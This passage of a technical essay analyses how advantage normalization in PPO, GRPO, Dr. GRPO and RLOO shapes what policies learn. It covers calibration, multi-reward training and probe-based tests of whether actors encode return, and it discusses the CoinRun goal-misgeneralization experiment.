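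Most of the robot policies in these studies sample each motor command from a bell curve, whose center and width the actor outputs, instead of choosing from a list of actions. Suppose the advantage falls by $\frac{k}{2}x^2$ when a command is a distance $x$ from the best one. With raw advantages and a separate entropy bonus of weight $t$, the curve's variance settles at $t/k$. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes $k$ ten times as large, so the variance falls to a tenth and the robot's movements become less random. With normalized advantages, the variance settles at $t\sigma/k$ if it settles at all, and because $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the advantages, also grows tenfold, the variance stays the same. Without an entropy bonus, as in Wang and colleagues' runs, the curve keeps narrowing, and its final width depends on how long training lasted as well as on the rewards.

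This prediction would be easy to test with the setup of Adkins and colleagues, who already trained raw and normalized agents at entropy weights from 0.001 to 10. An experimenter could multiply the rewards by ten, retrain both kinds of agent at the same settings, and compare their scores and the widths of their action distributions.

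## Normalizing within groups of answers in language-model training

Developers who train language models to reason often drop PPO's critic and instead compare several answers to the same prompt. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but shifts and rescales rewards separately for each prompt, whereas PPO code normalizes over a whole minibatch. GRPO therefore removes more information about reward than PPO does, including some that affects which answers are best.

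### One prompt, eight answers

For each prompt, the model writes $G$ answers and a checker or reward model scores each one. Every token in answer $i$ then gets the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

GRPO computes an answer's advantage as $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by $\sigma$. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that RLOO's advantages are exactly $G/(G-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. A slightly different learning rate makes up for that factor, so the important difference among the three methods is whether they divide by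 $\sigma$.

Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model writes eight answers. Each cell shows the advantage of a correct answer, then that of a wrong one.

| Correct answers | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none / 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +1 / −0.14 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.57 / −0.57 |
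| 7 of 8 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.14 / −1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 / none |

GRPO gives every answer an advantage of 0 both on a prompt that the model always solves, which has the highest possible return, and on a prompt that it never solves, which has the lowest. The standard deviation is also 0 in these cases, but the usual small constant in the denominator keeps the result at 0. With a critic that predicted 0.5 for both prompts, all eight advantages would be +0.5 on the first prompt and −0.5 on the second until the critic learned to predict their returns. GRPO has no critic, so no part of its loss trains a network to predict return in points. This removes one of the ways that the level of return could enter the hidden activations of a PPO actor.

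Group normalization also removes the relative reward scales of different prompts, which batch normalization preserves. Suppose a developer sets the reward at 5 for solving a hard problem and 1 for an easy one, to make the model concentrate on hard problems. If the model gets four of eight answers right on each problem, GRPO gives correct answers an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1 on both. Normalizing over a batch would leave the hard problem's advantages five times as large. GRPO normally applies its KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, so the penalty doesn't make the reward's scale matter again, as it can when it is part of the reward.

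### What the division does to pass-or-fail rewards

Bay and Yearick work out the exact update for one group with $k$ correct answers. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average direction of parameter change that makes the correct answers more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the wrong ones. A correct answer has an advantage of $(1 - k/G)/\sigma$ and a wrong one $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Averaging over the group gives

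$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i\, s_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{k}{G}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{G}\Big)(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The last step works because the variance of pass-or-fail rewards is $\frac{k}{G}(1-\frac{k}{G})$. GRPO's multiplier is $\sigma$, while Dr. GRPO's is $\sigma^2$ because it omits the division. For a group of eight with one correct answer, the multiplier is 0.33 in GRPO and 0.11 in Dr. GRPO. With four correct answers, it is 0.5 and 0.25. The group with one correct answer therefore gets 66% of the weight of the group with four in GRPO, and 44% in Dr. GRPO.

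In very large groups, $k/G$ approaches the model's true success rate $p$ on the prompt. Dr. GRPO's average update then equals $\nabla_\theta\, p$, so the method climbs the success rate itself. GRPO's is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

GRPO thus follows the gradient of the arcsine transform of the success rate, which statisticians have long used to even out the noise in proportions. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising the success rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.10 to the transform, while raising it from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, adds 0.19. The success rate and its transform are both highest when the model solves every prompt, but they weight gains differently when improving on one prompt makes the model worse at another.

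The level of return therefore affects the size of GRPO's updates through a multiplier that Dr. GRPO doesn't use. This multiplier carries little information about the level, since it is the same for a prompt with a 5% success rate as for one with a 95% success rate. It also only scales the updates, and doesn't train the model to represent the success rate.

Real groups are too small for the limit to hold on hard prompts. When the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update, and the average update is only 54% of its large-group value. Reaching 95% of that value takes a group of 69 answers, compared with 11 for a prompt that the model solves half the time.

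Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. They also found that, for very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

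The simulation had 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, which set its success rate. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, and Dr. GRPO had raised it to 88%. But GRPO's multiplier is at least twice Dr. GRPO's in every mixed group, so unless the learning rates made up for this, part of GRPO's lead comes from larger steps. Because the prompts shared no parameters, training on one also couldn't affect the others, whereas in a language model it can.

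#### Throwing away unanimous groups

Many developers discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and replace them with groups from other prompts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that the remaining groups give a biased estimate of the success rate. At a true rate of 5%, groups of eight that contain at least one correct and one wrong answer have an average success rate of about 15%. The group mean is therefore too high a baseline for hard prompts and too low a baseline for easy ones. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, and that it can also occur with graded rewards between 0 and 1.

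This is an error in the estimated advantages, but its effect on training is less clear. A unanimous group would have contributed nothing to the update anyway. With Dr. GRPO's advantages, discarding such groups doesn't change the direction of each prompt's average update, and it scales up all these updates equally if the developer keeps drawing prompts at random to fill the batch. Yang and colleagues report better scores on five mathematics benchmarks with a method that corrects for the error by giving hard prompts more weight, but the improvement may come from the extra weight rather than from correcting the error.

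### Graded rewards and very small gaps

Normalizing loses more information with graded rewards than with pass-or-fail rewards, where the gap between a good answer and a bad one is always the same size. A group of three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.41, and the rewards normalize to −1.22, 0 and +1.22. A group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 has a standard deviation of 0.041, and its rewards normalize to the same values. Training therefore pushes the model equally hard toward the best answer in each group, even though the best answer in the second group is just slightly better than the others, perhaps only because of noise in the reward model. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the best and worst answers ±0.5 in the first group and ±0.05 in the second.

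Group normalization can make a small penalty count as much as a wrong answer. In *Magistral*'s reward function, a correct mathematics answer earns 1 point in total, and an answer that approaches the length limit loses up to 0.1. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct but one is long enough to lose 0.05. Group normalization would give the long answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, the same advantages as in a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one. *Magistral* instead subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch, which keeps the penalty small relative to mistakes elsewhere in the minibatch.

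When a group has two answers, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the reward gap, as Cho and Han proved. They also tested training on so few comparisons, using evolution strategies to train language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and question classification. With two pairs of random parameter changes per step, accuracy fell toward zero in all six cases when they normalized the reward differences. It never collapsed when they used the raw differences, though the smallest model didn't improve on the arithmetic problems. This fits their point that only raw updates shrink as the reward gaps do. GRPO with two answers per prompt normalizes rewards in the same way, but it uses gradients, so the experiment only suggests that it could have the same problem.

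In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on writing and instruction-following prompts, scoring each answer between 0 and 1 by combining a checklist, an overall grade and automatic tests. They computed advantages within groups without dividing by the standard deviation, and the models' average scores across five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The result shows that the division isn't necessary for learning from graded rewards, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving it out.

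More detailed rewards don't always help, however an algorithm normalizes them. Magistral's developers compared pass-or-fail rewards for programming problems with rewards equal to the fraction of tests passed. Fractional rewards led them to discard only a third as much data, because fewer groups contained only answers with identical rewards. But after 250 training steps, a 24-billion-parameter model trained with fractional rewards scored 2% lower on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The developers suspected that partial credit for incorrect programs gives the model a misleading signal.

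### Predicting random outcomes

The clearest evidence that the division can change what a policy learns comes from tasks where chance decides which answer scores best. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. Each question had one recorded outcome, and an answer's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. An answer of 70% gets $\ln 0.7$ if the event happens and $\ln 0.3$ if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

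#### Synthetic questions

Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and outcomes were sampled with that probability. The "language model" was a table of parameters that, given the category, picked one of 99 tokens standing for probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it with GRPO, GRPO without the division, RLOO and PPO. PPO's critic had one parameter per category.

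They measured *expected calibration error* by sorting the predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of the event in each bin. They also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question where the event happened has a higher stated probability than one where it didn't.

The second experiment used real data from CRISPR screens, in which biologists lower the activity of one gene at a time and record how the cell's other genes respond. Bereket and Leskovec asked Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to estimate the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, that suppressing a given gene would have a strong effect on a given pattern of gene activity. They balanced the data between strong and weak effects and tested the model on genes whose suppression it hadn't seen in training.

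| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic questions, the trained GRPO model gave the lowest available probability to every category whose true probability was below 50% and the highest to every category above it. Always predicting 1% or 99% in this way would give an expected calibration error of about 0.24 on this data, which fits the measured 0.239. The model's output therefore shows only which side of 50% the true probability is on. That is enough to choose between yes and no, so all four methods had the same accuracy, 75%, when Bereket and Leskovec counted any prediction above 50% as a yes.

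Taking ten gradient steps per batch instead of one, with clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.001, raised PPO's error only to 0.008 and left GRPO's at 0.239, so clipping didn't cause GRPO's larger error. In the CRISPR experiment, the researchers tested GRPO and three other methods at the point in training where the other three did best on validation data. GRPO's validation reward had begun to drop much earlier, so an earlier checkpoint might have looked better, but the researchers wanted to see where its predictions ended up.

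#### Why dividing by the group's spread causes overconfidence

This happens because all answers in a group are scored against the same recorded outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the answers in a group give 70% while the other half give 90%.

| | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Lead of 90%, raw | Lead of 90%, normalized |
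|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.25 | +2 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −1.10 | −2 |
| Average | | | | −0.15 | +0.8 |

With raw rewards, the overconfident answer usually wins by a little and sometimes loses by a lot, so it does worse on average. Normalization makes every win and loss the same size, so the update favors the overconfident answer because it wins 70% of the time. Once most answers give 90%, the same comparison favors answers that give 99%.

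Bereket and Leskovec derive the general version for large groups. For a stated probability $\hat{p}$ and a true probability $p$, GRPO's average advantage is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\big(r(\hat{p},1) - \mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\big(r(\hat{p},0) - \mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0}$$

where $r(\hat{p},1)$ is the reward if the event happens, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The subscript 0 marks the case where it doesn't happen. If the two standard deviations are equal, the formula is the true advantage divided by a constant. This is roughly the case at the start of training, when the policy picks probabilities uniformly. As the policy concentrates above 50%, $\sigma_0$ grows larger than $\sigma_1$, because $\ln(1-\hat{p})$ changes faster than $\ln \hat{p}$ there. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than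 the reward for it, and the more overconfident the policy becomes, the stronger this bias gets. They calculated a similar bias for a reward based on squared error, but didn't train a model with it.

In this task, GRPO divides rewards by a different number for each outcome, so it discards the ratio between what an answer gains if it is right and what it loses if it is wrong. A model needs that ratio to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Discarding only the unit of reward seems safe, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change GRPO's updates or the true best answer.

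These experiments don't show that PPO's own advantage normalization causes overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec give PPO's advantage as the reward minus the critic's prediction, and don't say whether their code also normalized it over minibatches. Normalizing over minibatches would probably do much less harm than normalizing within groups of answers, because a minibatch with many questions contains both wins and losses, so the code divides them by the same number and keeps their ratio. The bias could return in very small minibatches, where the standard deviation depends heavily on a few outcomes. A direct test would be to train a model with PPO on the same synthetic questions, with and without normalization, using minibatches of different sizes.

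#### Training a model to state its expected return

If a question has a pass-or-fail reward, the probability that the model's answer is correct is also its expected reward. Some methods now train models to state this probability. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, describe an earlier method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result. Because this reward depends on the stated confidence, it trains the policy to state an estimate of its level of return, even though training subtracts each group's level from the advantages.

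Zhang and colleagues use a version that doesn't need an answer key. It treats the model's most common answer as correct and trains the stated confidence to match how often the model gave that answer. They compute separate advantages for the answer and the confidence, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. On the MATH500 benchmark, the calibration error of Qwen3-4B fell from 0.155 to 0.029. This shows that advantages measured from the group mean can train a usable estimate of the model's own success rate. Because the training target is agreement among the model's answers, the confidence estimates correctness only to the extent that more frequent answers are more often correct.

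### Experiments where the choice hardly mattered

*Magistral* found no effect of normalization on benchmark scores or on the growth in answer length, which is consistent with the calibration results. Whether a mathematics answer is correct doesn't depend on chance, so the best policy under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO is to solve every problem. The two methods differ in how much weight they give to hard and easy problems, and *Magistral* had removed most of the extreme ones. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem and dropped problems that the model never solved or solved too often. Together with other filters, this reduced about 700,000 mathematics problems to 38,000. Between success rates of 20% and 80%, the extra weight from dividing by the standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, varies only between 2 and 2.5.

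In *Part I*, a study of common tricks in language-model training, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the data. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy or hard mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and 1,024 answers per batch. On easy problems, the models soon got nearly every answer right, and the standard deviation of the rewards became small. Training was then more stable and effective without the division. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and the division made little difference.

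This test subtracted the mean of the whole batch rather than of each group, so it didn't isolate the effect of GRPO's own division. With a batch mean of 0.5, every answer in an all-correct group gets a raw advantage of +0.5 instead of 0. By the baseline identity, this constant adds nothing to the gradient on average, but it adds noise. The result still fits what Qi and colleagues found with a critic, where normalization caused the most trouble on problems the model could already solve.

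Liu and colleagues also found that, after subtracting the group mean, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked better than dividing by the group's. They attribute this to smaller and steadier updates. This combination, which is similar to Magistral's, removes each prompt's average reward, as GRPO does, but preserves how large the reward gaps on one prompt are relative to those on another.

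### Several rewards at once

Developers often reward a model for several things, such as correctness, format and length. The usual approach adds the rewards and normalizes the sum. According to *GDPO* (2026), this gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. For two answers, total rewards of 0 and 2 normalize to the same pair of values as totals of 0 and 1. *GDPO* instead normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results.

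The division causes only part of the problem. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves that an answer's GRPO advantage depends on its rewards only through their weighted sum. If the weights are equal, an answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for detail therefore gets the same advantage as one in the same group that scores 0 and 1. This also holds without normalization, and in PPO, because adding the rewards discards the individual scores.

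Normalizing separately does make small rewards count for more. Suppose the model writes four answers, earning 1 point for a correct answer and between 0.50 and 0.54 for style:

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Normalized sum | Sum of normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good style | 1 | 0.54 | +1.04 | +2 |
| Correct, poor style | 1 | 0.50 | +0.96 | 0 |
| Wrong, good style | 0 | 0.54 | −0.96 | 0 |
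| Wrong, poor style | 0 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −2 |

Style hardly matters when the code normalizes the sum of the rewards, but with separate normalization a gap of 0.04 points in style matters as much as a gap of 1 point in correctness. A correct answer in poor style is then no better than a wrong answer in good style. Separate normalization preserves which rewards differed but discards the relative scale that the designer set between them. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the related criticism that separate normalization still weights the rewards implicitly and that conflicting goals can still interfere.

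Whether to normalize each reward separately before summing depends on whether the designer meant the rewards' original scales. If the scales were arbitrary, separate normalization can help. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared this method with normalizing the sum on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping the prompts, optimizer and random seeds the same. With separate normalization, accuracy stayed at its peak, while with a normalized sum it peaked early and then drifted down. The paper's explanation is that the reward with the larger variance dominates the sum. *LightningRL* (2026) found that separate normalization made it much rarer for two answers in a group to have nearly equal advantages. Neither result shows that the policy learned the tradeoff the designer wanted, because accuracy can be higher and advantages more distinct even when the rewards are weighted wrongly.

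### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the group mean is harmless on average only if an answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers in its group. Developers who want varied answers often break this condition by adding a bonus for being different from the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean then changes the objective, because an answer that raises the other answers' bonuses also raises the mean subtracted from its own reward.

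With two answers per prompt, each answer differs equally from the other, so both get the same bonus and subtracting the mean removes it completely. Each answer gets an advantage of 0, whether the group contains two different good answers or two copies of one good answer. Larger groups keep part of the bonus, a third of its proper weight with four answers and three sevenths with eight, but always less than half. Here the reward level a group shares contains the information the designer wanted the model to learn, and even Dr. GRPO and RLOO remove it.

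Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, rewarding a model for matching the distribution of people's answers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on two answers per question. With GRPO without the division, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, and it reduced the error to 0.08.

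## Testing a trained policy for information about return

To find out whether a particular policy encodes the level or the unit of its return, a researcher needs its training code and the means to retrain it. The researcher should first check the code for ways that reward can reach the actor other than through advantages, then retrain the policy under altered rewards, and then measure its activations. Tests of behavior in new situations should come last, because they take the most work to design and the earlier results help to interpret them.

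### Routes that bypass the advantages

When the actor and critic share layers, the critic's loss trains the actor's activations to predict return. The surest way to check for this is to compute the value loss alone on one batch and inspect its gradient for every parameter the actor uses. If these gradients are all 0, the critic doesn't train the actor's layers. They are also 0 when the code shares layers but blocks the value loss from changing them. Joint gradient clipping doesn't give the actor information about which states have high return, because it multiplies the actor's whole gradient by one number.

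Some algorithms train the actor to predict return on purpose. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO, does this. After every 32 rounds of PPO updates in their settings, PPG makes six passes over all the data from those rounds and minimizes

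$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{V}^{\text{aux}}(s_t) - \hat{V}_t)^2\big] + \beta_c\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The first term of PPG's auxiliary loss trains an extra output on the actor's own layers to predict the return targets $\hat{V}_t$. The second term keeps the action probabilities close to what they were. PPG therefore adds information about return to the actor's activations that a test of action probabilities alone could miss.

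Reward can also appear in the actor's input, as it does for recurrent policies trained with the meta-learning method RL². Many Atari games print the score on the screen. A language model's prompt may include the number of points each question is worth, or a tool may return the test results that determine its reward. A researcher can test whether a policy uses such an input by changing only that input and measuring how much the action probabilities change, as Suau did by flipping the bit that indicates whether the agent has the key.

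Some tasks require information about return. If a game's exit opens only after the player has collected 20 points, the best action depends on the points so far. If the player can leave at any time for a payment of 5 points, the best action depends on whether the remaining return is above or below 5. Pure advantage training teaches the actor to track these quantities, because actions chosen without regard to them have negative advantages. Training a model to state its chance of success, as Zhang and colleagues did, works the same way.

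Before reinforcement learning, a language model may already be able to predict from the text alone which answers will score well, so the starting checkpoint should go through the same tests as the trained model.

If one of these routes is open, the researcher can close it and retrain. If it stays open, a later test may correctly find that the policy has information about return, but it won't show that the information came through the advantages.

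### Paired runs with altered rewards

The next step is to train the same setup several times, changing only the reward. The last two columns assume that the critic has learned the new returns and that the code doesn't rescale rewards before the critic receives them.

| Run | Reward | Critic's predictions | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $r$ | $V$ | baseline |
| Unit | $10r$ | $10V$ | same as baseline |
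| Level | $r$ plus a constant, corrected at the end of the episode | $V + c$ | same as baseline |
| Level by context | the same addition, but only in episodes with a blue background | $V + c$ in blue episodes, $V$ in others | same as baseline |

If episodes can end, the level run has to add its constant through potential-based shaping, with a potential of $-c$ in every non-terminal state.

If the code under test scales rewards, the unit run is almost redundant, because the final policy can't contain information about a unit that neither network received. The extra points in the level run change the scaling, so in that run it is better to divide rewards by a constant taken from the baseline run.

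The comparison is fairer if the critic fits the returns of the untrained policy before the actor's first update, because a unit or constant the critic hasn't learned yet then distorts the early advantages less. Rounding will also make the runs drift apart, since one differently sampled action changes all the data that follow. Multiplying by 8 instead of 10 avoids most rounding, because computers store numbers in binary, but each reward function still needs several runs. A difference between the $r$ runs and the $10r$ runs is meaningful only if it is larger than the usual difference between two $r$ runs with different random seeds.

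To compare the policies, the researcher feeds the same recorded states to every trained actor and plots each logit gap from the $10r$ run against the same gap from the $r$ run. A slope near 1 means the gaps don't depend on the reward's scale, and a slope near 10 means they grow in proportion to it. At the settling point, the slope should be 1 with normalized advantages and a separate entropy bonus. With a KL penalty inside an unscaled reward, it should be 10 for the part of each gap that training added to the reference model's. Without a regularizer, the slope is hard to interpret because the gaps also grow with training time.

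Activations are harder to compare, because neuron 12 in one network needn't correspond to neuron 12 in another. Researchers usually use a *probe*, a small predictor fitted to estimate a quantity such as return from a network's activations. However, the probe's fitted coefficients supply the unit and zero point. Suppose one activation is 0.3 in the north room and −0.3 in the south room. The probe $5 + 13.3x$ turns these into 9 and 1. If the rewards are ten times larger and the activation stays the same, the probe $50 + 133x$ turns them into 90 and 10. Both probes are equally accurate, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the activations record the unit. It is more useful to measure the activation gap between the two rooms relative to how much the activations vary in general. If this gap is about the same under $r$ and $10r$, the activations don't record the unit.

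The same problem explains the last run in the table. A constant added to every state's return only shifts the probe's zero point, so no probe can detect it. In the run with the blue background, the extra return varies between episodes. If the background is random and irrelevant to which action is best, training only on advantages puts no lasting pressure on the actor to represent it. The researcher can check whether the actor's activations separate blue episodes from others more strongly in this run than in the baseline run. We should expect little or no difference if the actor and critic are separate networks and the critic is accurate. If they share layers, the critic has to represent the background, and its loss will put information about the background into the activations the actor uses.

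Published experiments cover parts of this design. Hsu and colleagues divided rewards by a constant but compared the agents' scores. Suau measured changes in action probabilities under a single reward function. Garcin and colleagues measured activations but compared network designs and training objectives rather than reward scales.

### What the activations predict

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO, PPG and a variant of PPG on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels. In some agents the actor and critic shared the layers that process the screen image, and in others each had its own. After training, the researchers measured the *mutual information* between these layers' output and four other quantities. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

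The percentages below are for PPO. Each compares the layers of a separate actor or critic with those of an agent whose actor and critic share one set.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from this point on | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two sets of activations come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

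Most of this fits the two networks' jobs, since the critic needs information about the current level and what is coming, while the actor needs information that bears on the present choice. The 37% in the second row is surprising because the critic's loss trains shared layers to predict return, but nothing trains a separate actor to do so. A quick reader might conclude that the advantages themselves teach the actor about return.

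Garcin and colleagues tested this explanation and found no support for it in PPO. They divided the information about return in the actor's activations by the information about return in the screen images, which gives the share of the available information that the actor's layers extract. That share was 89.3% with shared layers and 90.1% with separate ones, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. Because the share hardly changed, the 37% increase in the actor's information implies that agents with separate layers reached situations where the images contained roughly a third more information about return.

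Their explanation is that the critic, which affects the actor only through the advantages, biases the actor toward collecting data that help the critic learn. In support, they gave the critic an extra objective that arranges its activations according to differences in state value, and in most cases the images the agent saw then contained more information about return. A simpler cause may also contribute, since separate agents played better, and the return of a player who rarely makes random mistakes is easier to predict from the screen. The agents also differed in how they were trained, since the shared network made three passes over each batch, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine.

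The 90% figure is interesting because an actor doesn't need to keep this information. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It earns reward for accepting good parts and rejecting defective ones, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The best actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The return depends mostly on how many parts are left to inspect, which is irrelevant to that choice. A perfect critic needs the number of parts left but not whether the current part is defective, so an actor that received only what the critic needs could do no better than reject every part.

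Real actors still kept most of the information about return, though they discarded other information. Actors that shared layers with the critic kept 65% of the available information about the level's identity, while separate actors kept 52%. Training the separate actor to also predict the game's dynamics lowered its share of the information about return to about 63%, with a standard error of 12 points. So the actor's layers don't have to keep 90% of the information about return, but ordinary PPO training doesn't make them discard it. The 90% figure may also be too high. Garcin and colleagues note that their estimator sometimes underestimates the information in high-dimensional images, which would inflate any share calculated from it.

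Even a share of 100% would leave both of our questions open. Mutual information doesn't depend on units or on the zero point. For any $a \neq 0$ and any $b$,

$$I(Z;\, aV + b) = I(Z;\, V)$$

where $Z$ stands for the activations and $V$ for the return. A researcher who multiplied all Procgen rewards by ten and kept the same policy would be measuring the same quantity, though an estimator based on distances between data points might give a slightly different answer.

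Mutual information also cannot separate an estimate of value from features of the state that happen to predict value. Suppose the coin-flipping player visits both rooms of the two-room game equally often. The returns of 10, 8, 2 and 0 are then equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing the room leaves two possible returns, or 1 bit, so an activation that identifies the room carries 1 bit of information about return. This is true of an activation that equals 9 in the north and 1 in the south, and also of one that only detects the north room's green walls. An untrained network whose random layers pass on the wall color would get the same score.

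The simplest control is to run the same measurement on an untrained network and on the raw input, which shows how much of the result training produced. A stronger control uses many rooms, say 20, whose wall colors have no systematic relation to their payoffs, and fits a probe on 15 of them and tests it on the other five. The probe should predict the payoffs of the new rooms well if the network represents payoff in the same way for all rooms, but it has no basis for predicting them if the network only encodes colors. The probe may well fail on a separate actor and succeed on a network with shared layers, even though both would score 100% on mutual information if they preserved the color.

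Even if a probe passes the control, the actor may not use the information the probe found. To test whether it does, the researcher can shift the activations in the north room along the probe's direction until the probe's output is 1 instead of 9, then check whether the action probabilities change. The shift shouldn't affect the choice between levers in the room, since that choice doesn't depend on the level. But if the policy compares offers with an estimate of its return, the shift should change the action probabilities when the player is offered a sure 5 points.

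### When actor and critic disagree

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) also compares an actor's behavior directly with its critic's predictions in CoinRun, where the agent kept running to the right after the experimenters moved the coin. The agent trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and lay next to a wall. The actor and critic shared their image-processing layers.

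The critic evaluated 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had evidently learned to predict return from the wall or something near it, which worked perfectly in training.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back after passing through. They conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" as a proxy for reaching the coin, while the actor had learned "move right".

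This result is good evidence against inferring a policy's goals from its critic, even when the two share layers. It is weaker evidence about whether the actor has its own estimate of return. During training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so no update taught the actor what to do on the far side. An actor with a poor estimate of return, or one that doesn't use its estimate in unfamiliar places, could also have kept running.

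Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. In a maze game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys limited the reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. The actor may have learned a habit of fetching keys, because doing so nearly always had a positive advantage in training. Or it may have learned to estimate return by counting keys, and applied this estimate where it no longer held. To distinguish a habit from an estimate, a test has to use options whose values the policy has had ample opportunity to learn.

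### A transfer test from psychology

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. To study motivation in schizophrenia, Gold and colleagues published a test in 2012 that separates learning which option is better in its context from learning what each option is worth. Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2017) repeated it with easier pictures in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy*.

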